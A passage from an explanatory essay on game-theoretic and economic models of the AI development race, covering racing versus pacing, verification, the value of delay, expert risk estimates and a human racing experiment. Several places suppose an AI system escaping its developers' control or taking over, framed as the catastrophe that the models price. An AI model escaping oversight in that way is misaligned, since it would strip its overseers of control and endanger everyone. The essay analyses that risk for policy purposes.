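| 20% | 0 | −1,000 | −1,240 | −1,480 | Stag hunt |

The payoff for second place doesn't affect the switch at 10 percent, because a player can't lose to a rival that isn't building. But it does affect how much the players need to trust each other. When the chance of disaster is 20 percent, a player should refrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will also refrain is above 19 percent. If a player that came second lost 1,000 points instead of gaining 400, that threshold would rise to 44 percent.

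Fear of second place matters more in Abraham and colleagues' model because someone wins even if both countries are careful, so accelerating reduces the chance of coming second. If B fell from 20 to −900, the cost needed to turn their game into a stag hunt would rise from 16 to 200.

A ban also requires a higher risk of disaster to hold than careful development does. Suppose winning is worth 100, coming second 20, and a disaster −900. With *x* at 0.3, two countries can both stay careful if accelerating adds more than 1.8 percentage points to the chance of disaster. They can both refrain from building only if the total chance of disaster is above 10 percent. The threshold is higher for a ban because each country gives up a prize worth 100, rather than the edge worth 16 that it gives up by developing carefully. Anyone who calls the AI race a stag hunt should therefore specify which kind of restraint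 they mean.

The value of zero for not building is debatable, because people who would have lived longer with AI's help lose something if nobody builds it. If that loss were worth 500 points to each player in the earlier example, the switch would come at 15 percent instead of 10. A leader who hoped that AI would prevent their own death from old age might value winning almost as much as they feared a disaster, which would move the switch close to 50 percent. But a ban that only postponed building would give up less.

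Assuming that only the winner's AI matters may make building look safer than it is. Suppose instead that each AI independently had a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If both players built, the total chance would be 36 percent. A player whose rival was building would then expect −2,792 points from building too and −1,480 from refraining. Refraining would be better whatever the rival did.

The players may also disagree about the danger, in which case one optimist is enough to start the race. A player who puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent will build no matter what its rival does. A rival who puts it at 20 percent would prefer that nobody built, but will build too if it expects the first player to go ahead.

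### Firms that can change their speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change their development speed at any time, from 0 (a full stop) to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster could end both firms' profits at a yearly rate λ, called the hazard, which is constant in the simplest version of the model.

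When the firms race, both develop at full speed. When they pace, both start at the safety limit and advance at speed *g*, so they stay safe. A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's lowers it at rate β. Let *r* be the rate at which the firms discount future money. For each dollar of current yearly profit, the two plans are then worth:

Both pace: 1 / (*r* − *g* × (α − β))

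Both race: 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Suppose *r* is 0.05, α − β is 0.02 and *g* is 0.5. Pacing is then worth 25 dollars. Racing is worth 33.3 dollars if there is no hazard, 25 if the hazard is 0.01 and 20 if it is 0.02. Mutual pacing therefore pays both firms more than racing once the hazard exceeds 0.01, or about 1 percent a year.

That alone doesn't make pacing an equilibrium. A firm considering speeding up has to compare pacing with racing while its rival is still pacing, and racing is more profitable then than when the rival is at full speed. For example, suppose α is 0.06, β is 0.04, and each firm has to choose one speed and keep it forever. The table gives one firm's payoffs.

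| Hazard a year | Both pace | Only this firm races | Both race | Only the rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25 | 66.7 | 28.6 | 15.4 | Deadlock |
| 2% | 25 | 33.3 | 20 | 12.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4% | 25 | 20 | 14.3 | 10 | Stag hunt |

At a hazard of 2 percent, both firms would prefer mutual pacing, but each could gain 8.3 dollars by speeding up if its rival never responded. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival does respond. A firm that speeds up soon faces a competitor at full speed, so it can expect about 20 dollars instead of 33.3 and does better to keep pacing.

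They prove that the outcome depends on two cutoffs, 1 and 3 percent a year in this example. Below 1 percent, racing is an equilibrium and firms can't sustain pacing. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 3 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't.

When the hazard is high, firms don't keep racing constantly, because a firm that gets ahead would rather slow down for a while, even if its rival keeps racing. It can stay at the safety limit until the rival catches up, and that time without danger is worth more to it than the lead it gives up. Firms that had to choose one speed forever wouldn't have this option, so they could still get stuck in a race at a 4 percent hazard.

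In the middle range, firms that expect a race will race, although both would prefer to pace. A public call for pacing, like those AI company leaders made in 2026, could therefore help even without a law if it changed what firms expect of each other. Below the lower cutoff, firms prefer to race, so such a call would achieve nothing.

The starting point also matters. If both firms are already beyond the safety limit, they have to stop and wait, and they remain in danger while they do. With a hazard of 2 percent, two level firms would wait up to about nine years for safety research to catch up, but would race if it took longer. Faster safety research also makes pacing more attractive, since firms give up less growth. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower the first cutoff from 1 percent a year to 0.2 percent.

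Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. If rivals learn about a system only when its developer releases it, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before they respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with this delay, pacing at a hazard of 2 percent can be sustained with delays of up to 15.7 years, but pacing at 1.1 percent only with delays of up to about 15 months. These limits are so long because profits in the example grow by only a few percent a year. If every rate were ten times as high, the limits would be about 19 months and six weeks, respectively.

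Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who can see a company's unreleased systems could shorten the delay. But their proofs cover only two firms, both of which know the hazard. Evaluators at the two leading companies wouldn't reveal a third company catching up, and the leaders might disagree about which side of a cutoff they were on.

### The argument that a rival will race anyway

Many people in the United States argue that their country has to race because China will. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in 2024, in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the Gulf War, an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years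 in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that an authoritarian government with such a lead could make its rule permanent.

Aschenbrenner argues that China can compete because it builds power plants faster than the United States and could steal American research. He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". If a few months' lead could settle the contest, either side could break the treaty and win before the other caught up, and each would fear that the other was about to do so.

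This argument amounts to claiming that coming second is terrible. If coming second to a rival were as bad as a disaster with a 900-point loss, Abraham and colleagues' game would stay a prisoner's dilemma until accelerating raised the chance of disaster by about 22 percentage points. Someone who fears domination that much can consistently accept a serious risk of disaster.

But Aschenbrenner doesn't think a close race would be safe. With a two-month lead, the United States would have no time to be careful, while a two-year lead would let it spend six months on safety at a critical moment. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team that is far enough ahead takes no risks. However, a country can't set the size of its lead alone. If its rival speeds up in response, both reach general AI sooner and the gap may not grow. Aschenbrenner also warns that the United States could lose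 its whole lead to China through poor security, in which case protecting research might improve safety more than speeding it up.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is against a country's own interests. They expect racing to leave less time to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails one. Even an AI that did what its owners wanted could lead to catastrophe, for example if a rival started a war to prevent them from using it.

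They also doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else. Dominance might require a large lead over the second-best AI, which a rival could prevent by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centers. They show the effect of their arguments through a series of changes to one country's payoffs.

| What the payoffs take into account | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races | Game |
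|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The dangers of a mutual race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Doubts about the winner's dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| The benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose these numbers to illustrate their conclusions, so the table can't be evidence for them, but it shows which arguments matter most. Making a mutual race more dangerous leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. The game changes only when racing alone becomes less attractive or mutual restraint becomes more attractive. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the danger changes the game because *c* also reduces the payoff from racing alone.

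Even in the last row, racing is the better response to a rival that races. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. They cite a 2025 review that found no good evidence, in public statements or investment, that China was racing to general AI. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever the country does.

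If they are right about how rivals respond, a country might do better to hold back even with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the table's second row. Suppose its rival has a 40 percent chance of racing if the country holds back and a 90 percent chance if the country races. Holding back would then be worth 1.8 on average, and racing 1.3. The usual argument for racing treats the rival's choice as fixed, which is wrong if the rival can see what the country does and respond. The case for holding back is therefore strong if the rival is still undecided, but weak if it has already committed to racing.

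### What verification adds

Verification lets each side check whether the other is keeping an agreement, while enforcement penalizes a side that breaks it. How much either helps depends on which game they are playing.

In a deadlock, verification is useless to the players because each would race even if it could see everything the other did. To stop the race, outsiders would need a law or a treaty that the players didn't want.

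Verification alone isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. When *c* is 10 in Abraham and colleagues' example, a country that knows its rival is being careful still gains 6 by accelerating. A guaranteed penalty of more than 6 would turn the game into a stag hunt. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than 12. Verification helps more when the players meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other's cheating by accelerating too. For this to work, inspectors have to detect cheating before the cheater can win.

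Possible penalties include economic sanctions and sabotage. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, countries would threaten to use cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow the race for a while, but they warn that a mistaken belief about what was happening in a data center could start a war between nuclear powers.

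Verification helps most in a stag hunt, where a player who knows that its rival is cooperating has no reason to defect. The player needs enough evidence to trust its rival, but defection doesn't have to be punished. If *c* is 20, for example, inspections that raised a country's confidence in its rival from 60 to 90 percent would lead it to choose the careful pace.

Inspections could expose trade or military secrets. They could also become less effective as AI development changes. Large data centers are fairly easy to monitor, but more efficient methods could eventually let developers train dangerous systems without them.

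Better monitoring can undermine an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes two firms that can't restart once they stop, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. The danger is high enough that a reasonable firm would stop if its rival did, but each firm worries that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop.

In their main example, if time is measured in years, a race that nobody stops lasts an average of one year before disaster, and each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. If news of a stop takes an average of three years to arrive, two reasonable firms can agree to stop on the same day, though racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. If the news takes an average of one year, that agreement fails and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Each firm would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other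 has stopped, and the proof now arrives soon enough to be worth waiting for.

If the news takes six months to arrive, a firm can risk stopping first, because a reasonable rival would soon notice and follow. The dangerous middle range disappears if each firm thinks there is more than about a 12 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. Modest improvements in monitoring are therefore most likely to backfire when rivals barely trust each other.

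## Calculations that weigh earlier benefits against added risk

An agreement to slow down is worthwhile only if the added safety outweighs what people lose by waiting. Gan calculated how much faster AI labs move in a race than they would if they chose their pace together. Other researchers have asked how much economic growth and how many lives the public would lose by waiting.

### How much danger a month of delay removes

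Gan's scenario covers the 18 months in which racing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each lab divides its compute, meaning its chips, data centers and electricity, among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent. The lab chooses how much goes to capability research, and customers get the rest. Total compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research.

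The model divides the danger into two parts. "State hazard" comes from running the models that already exist, so it builds up with every month. "Step hazard" comes from creating a more capable model that might behave in unexpected ways, so it builds up with every advance. Safety knowledge reduces both. The hazard at any moment is:

(*h* + *k* × *f*) × exp(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard per unit of progress, *f* is the speed of progress and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64 percent.

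Delay therefore lowers risk by letting labs reach each level of capability knowing more about safety, but raises it by keeping them at that level longer. At the racing pace, the first effect is about four times as large as the second. The hazard over the 18 months adds up to 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If every lab took one month longer, the total would fall by about 0.083 and the chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent. Gan calls this reduction of 0.083, or 8.3 percent, the value of a month.

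### Why a racing lab won't wait

A lab that slows down by a month on its own loses 0.25 percent of the value of its earnings because it collects them a month later, and another 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize, for a total loss of 2.75 percent.

In return the world becomes safer, but only one of the three labs has slowed, so the total hazard falls by a third of the value of a month. The lab therefore waits only if the value of a month is more than three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent. Gan calls this threshold the racing hurdle. For *N* labs, it is:

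*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

The monthly discount rate is *r*, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. The prize is a share π of everything the labs have at stake, and Gan sets π at one half. The hurdle has three parts.

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | *r* | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (*N* − 1) × *r* | 0.5 |
| Contest for the prize | κ × (*N* − 1) × π | 7.5 |

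The hazard externality arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. The contest part is business stealing, since a lab that gets ahead improves its odds by lowering its rivals' odds. A common rule leaves the labs' relative positions unchanged and makes them count the whole danger, so only the 0.25 percent remains. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much added safety in return for a month's delay as the labs would if they decided together.

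The 7.5 percent is how strong the contest would have to be to explain the assumed speed of the race. Gan chose κ to fit that speed, so the figure isn't a measurement.

### How much slower the labs would go together

The table gives the outcome for three labs under different conditions.

| Condition | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
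| The labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may delay by a year at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A share of 0.06 percent would still be more than all the compute a lab started with, because 69 months of doubling every half-year would multiply its total by about 2,900.

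Removing the contest alone eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that a common rule would eliminate. Removing the hazard externality alone eliminates 42. These reductions overlap because each problem makes the other worse. A lab that ignores most of the danger gives more weight to the prize. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the 69 points.

One lab's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule for all three labs. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent of compute, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what a common rule at 0.06 percent would achieve. If the rivals didn't react, the chance would be about 61 percent, so most of the reduction comes from the first lab's own restraint.

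Extra safety work also reduces risk less when nothing limits the labs' speed. When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs responded by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe fell to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent when a common rule also limited speed. In the model, audits like those in the White House accord of September 2026 would have the same weakness.

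### More labs, open research and a lower risk

With two labs in the race, each puts 11 percent of its compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four labs, each puts in 95 percent, the maximum, and the chance rises to 81 percent. When another lab joins, each existing lab has one more rival to take the prize from and takes a smaller share of the danger into account.

This calculation assumes that the total danger at a given pace is the same regardless of the number of labs. If each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, a fourth or fifth lab may lead the others to slow down a little, but the total danger still rises with every added lab in Gan's examples, which go up to five. Polborn's finding that two can be the worst number of rivals came from a model in which a newcomer adds no separate source of danger.

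In the model, open research can end the race. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead. Any lab that speeds up moves every lab forward, so it takes into account all the danger it adds. The labs then slow down to the pace they would have chosen together.

Labs fall short of this ideal because they publish late and keep some findings private, which restores part of the reward for speed. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish. Gan treats the danger as an AI system escaping its developers' control, so the calculation leaves out the risk that the same publications could help someone use AI as a weapon.

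If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the labs still race much faster than is in their own interest. A common rule would lower the chance to 3.8 percent. But the racing hurdle is only 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common rule's, and the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap instead of 65. Below a risk of about 12 percent, the scenario becomes inconsistent, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would make the labs race harder than Gan assumed.

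### From the labs' interests to the public's

These results come from an assumed scenario, and they measure excess speed relative to the labs' own interests. Gan's calculation leaves out customers' gains and outsiders' losses, so comparing 18 months with 69 doesn't show what speed is best for society. At a slower pace, customers would wait longer for improvements, but the compute moved out of research would run existing AI for them.

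Suppose that a year of advanced AI would benefit the public by an amount *B*, and that a catastrophe would destroy a future worth *F*. A year's delay gives up about *B*. If it lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, it saves 0.01 × *F* on average, so it is worthwhile if *F* is more than 100 times *B*, or 100 years of benefits. If it lowers the risk by five points, the threshold falls to 20 years.

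The same comparison shows when each of Gan's hurdles would be right for society. Racing labs refuse to wait another month unless waiting removes at least 8.3 percent of hazard. That hurdle would be right only if the whole surviving future were worth about 12 months of AI's benefits. The hurdle in the 25 percent case would be right if the future were worth about five years of those benefits, and the common rule's hurdle would be right if it were worth 33 years.

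Someone who expects to enjoy AI for 40 years has more than 33 years of its benefits at stake, before discounting and not counting the rest of their life. So in this scenario the race is far too fast for almost everyone, while the pace under the labs' common rule could be somewhat too fast or too slow.

That conclusion depends on how much a delay improves safety. In Gan's model, if safety research achieved nothing, extra months would only add exposure to danger, and neither the labs nor the public would gain by slowing down.

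### What people would pay to avoid the risk

The value of the surviving future is hard to estimate, but American agencies already value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that this is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Suppose a year of AI's benefits were worth as much as everything people now consume in a year. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it removed about 0.6 percentage points of risk, even without counting future generations or AI's later benefits.

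Jones used the same figure to ask how much the United States should spend on making AI safer. During the coronavirus pandemic, the country gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Jones's main example assumes that AI poses a 1 percent risk of extinction over a decade and that spending could eliminate half of that risk. The best response would then be to spend 15.8 percent of national output every year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent, but in a third of them it was zero because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

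The $10 million figure comes from the trade-offs people make over small risks, so it may be a poor measure of the loss of everyone at once. But the calculation shows that a person can favor costly precautions for purely selfish reasons.

### How much risk economic growth can justify

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones considered a choice between using AI now and never using it. AI would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but bring a one-time risk of killing everyone. The largest acceptable risk depends mainly on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When a person's income doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

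| What AI brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited wealth immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |

When γ is 2, the first two rows differ little because even unlimited wealth adds little to well-being. If today's standard of living gives a person 6 units of well-being a year, unlimited wealth gives only 7. Someone whose income would otherwise never grow should accept at most a one in seven chance of death to get unlimited wealth. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of the same gain, which lowers the limit to one in fourteen.

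Longer life doesn't lose its value in this way. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people who value life highly will take a large risk for that. The case for hurrying is therefore much stronger if AI brings medical breakthroughs than if it mainly makes people richer.

But the table compares using AI now with giving it up forever, and a society would lose far less by waiting a year. With Jones's numbers and a γ of 2, delaying unlimited wealth by a year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 0.3 percentage points. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.7 points. A society that would accept a 29 percent risk rather than never have AI could still sensibly wait a year to reduce that risk slightly.

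### Lives lost while waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a safe superintelligence would end all deaths, that many more people would die for each year it was delayed.

The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.7 percent of the world's roughly 8.3 billion. A year's delay must therefore reduce extinction risk by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many living people as would die because of it. The same is true if the cures would take ten years to develop, since the delay would still push them back by a year. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, a reduction of about 0.4 points would be enough.

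Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If aging ended and people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. In that case, launching increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

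Like Jones's limits, these figures are little help in deciding whether to wait. Bostrom therefore also calculated the delay that maximizes the life expectancy of people alive today. The table lists some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when future years count as much as present ones.

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
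|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense when the danger is high and safety research progresses slowly but steadily. If progress is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little.

Discounting the future by 3 percent a year makes the best delays longer. With a 50 percent starting risk and 1 percent progress, the best delay goes from nothing to 29 years. This happens because discounting reduces the value of living for centuries compared with surviving the next few decades, whereas it makes a company hurry to collect its profits. If life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, as well as longer, discounting can favor an earlier launch.

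Bostrom's model exaggerates the harm of short delays. To give people an average of 40 years to live, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent die every year, more than three times the actual rate. Most people actually face a low risk of death now and a high risk later. With a 20 percent starting risk and 10 percent progress, using the actual death rate in Bostrom's formula raises the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. That is probably somewhat too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

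People also differ in how long they can wait. Somebody who is 85 or seriously ill may die during a delay that would matter little to a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time left.

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they have a system capable of general AI, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest during the pause, because researchers can study the actual system. A race makes such a pause difficult, because a leader that stops alone can wait only until a rival catches up, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. His argument for speed therefore doesn't support a race that continues until deployment.

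He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

### Counting people who haven't been born

Bostrom's calculations count only people who are alive today. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, while a year's delay would harm most of them very little. If humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years and every year counted equally, a year's delay that reduced the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would be worthwhile. Bostrom notes his earlier work showing that even very long delays can be justified if future people count and the delays make extinction less likely.

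Waiting also carries risks for future people. If there were a 0.1 percent chance each year of a nuclear war or pandemic that ended civilization, and a safe AI could prevent it, a year's delay would have to reduce AI risk by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) compares these dangers and finds that humanity could rationally accept an AI risk of a few percent, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. The head of an AI company who sincerely wants to survive might therefore still launch too early for the good of future generations.

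In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With a γ of 2 and unlimited wealth, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI has no effect on health. If AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer. But the model is again comparing building AI now with never building it. If humanity could build the same AI more safely a few years later, nearly all of those generations would still live longer.

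### Using AI gradually

A society can also develop AI quickly but introduce it slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector decides when to switch to a new technology. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors might then be unable to switch back.

In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, to about 8 percent after 20 years. The disaster would cause damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm and add the others as that chance falls. If the technology raises growth from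 2 to 2.6 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years.

If the technology raises growth to 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. In this model, faster growth justifies more caution because the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because the benefits last so long that a short delay loses only a small part of them. When the possible damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

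In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Each sector has a single firm, so this happens even without a race. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes on risky uses, or a temporary ban in the sectors where a disaster would do the most harm.

The weak point of Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for waiting is the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly from using it, they will learn little during a long wait, and it could be better to try the technology early in a few sectors that can easily switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that possibility for later work.

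### What experts think the risk is

Estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to near certainty. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and the averages were above 10 percent. Gan also cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25 percent chance that AI would take over by 2100. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent estimate is for development at full speed, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave the same figure for rapid progress with almost no safety effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, consider disaster almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current knowledge.

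Part of this disagreement comes from differences between the questions. An estimate that assumes a reckless race should be higher than one that allows for careful developers or for no superintelligence this century. But the gap between 5 and 75 percent is too large for wording alone to explain, and there is no record of past cases that could settle it.

In deciding whether to delay, the level of risk matters less than how much a year's delay would reduce it. The next table applies the test of whether a delay would save more of the people now alive, assuming that a safe AI would end all deaths. When the risk is high, a smaller reduction is enough to justify a delay, because an early launch would probably fail to save the people who would have died during the wait.

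| Chance that AI kills everyone if launched now | Points a year's delay must remove | Points removed at 1% progress a year | Points removed at 10% progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.75 | 7.5 |

If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, someone who accepts the survey's 5 percent median should launch now, while someone who accepts its 10 percent median should wait. If a year removes just a hundredth, waiting saves lives only at the highest of the four risks. Surveys on the likelihood of catastrophe can't settle whether to wait, because they don't measure how much safer AI would be after another year of work.

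## Experiments with people and with language models

Models of AI races predict what well-informed, self-interested players would do. Real people may misjudge the odds, copy each other or take a chance because they hate losing. Researchers can test the predictions by having volunteers play a simulated race for real money.

### A race between pairs of strangers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran such a race online and published the results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They based the game on a theoretical model from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which a developer that skips safety procedures saves money and moves faster but may suffer a disaster of its own.

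Each participant played a company and faced one randomly chosen rival. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step forward and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. With the single-round payoffs given earlier, an unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a safe one, whatever the rival did.

A race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The expected length was nine rounds. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

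The winner could then lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, from zero to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent in different versions of the game. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Each player could see the other's last move, progress and accumulated risk.

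The table gives one player's expected points if both players stick to the same move for the whole race.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Only this player unsafe | Both unsafe | Only the rival unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

But players could change their minds, and a tiny lead was enough to win. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the prize by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move creates only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so it raises the player's average score from 59 points to about 99. Players therefore had an incentive to make an unsafe move in every version.

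### What the players did

Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected more safe play when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players chose the unsafe move about 56 percent of the time in both versions. They also expected people's general taste for risk to predict their moves. Each participant had first chosen one of six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70, but this choice barely predicted how the person would race.

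The researchers added the version with a 10 percent maximum after people didn't behave as their original model predicted. Unsafe play was more common in that version, at 64 percent. This is some evidence that people respond to danger, but 69 percent of the participants in that version were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two. The difference in unsafe play was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

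Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so, and when they were behind. These two patterns stood out and gave the paper its title and main message. The table gives estimates from three versions of the analysis. A positive number means more unsafe play. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real association, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

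| | Main analysis | Leaving out the player's first move | Preregistered type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) |
| Each step further ahead | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |

By the main estimates, a player who would otherwise choose the unsafe move half the time chooses it about 65 percent of the time if the rival has made an unsafe move, and about 57 percent of the time if the player is one step behind.

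The evidence that players copy their rivals is fairly good, though it is weaker in the preregistered type of statistical model. That model allows each pair its own usual level of unsafe play, which could remove a false sign of copying or hide some real copying. Copying would also fit decades of experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which many people repeat the other player's last move.

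The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. It passes the usual threshold in only one of the three analyses, and the estimate applies only when both players had just played safe. If the player's own last move was unsafe, the estimate changes sign, and being ahead goes with more unsafe play. When Domingos and Han estimated a single average effect for all situations, leaders were slightly more likely to play unsafe, though that result was weak too. Players also get ahead by playing unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of a lead from the habits that produced it. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would be a better test.

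The study also includes an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more points spread by imitation. At the model's main setting, the rates of unsafe play are about 99, 98 and 2 percent for the three levels of risk, compared with 64, 56 and 56 percent among people. Real players were thus far less sensitive to the size of the danger than the theory predicts. A version of the model that fits better assumes that players make many mistakes and only weakly imitate success.

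### What this race leaves out

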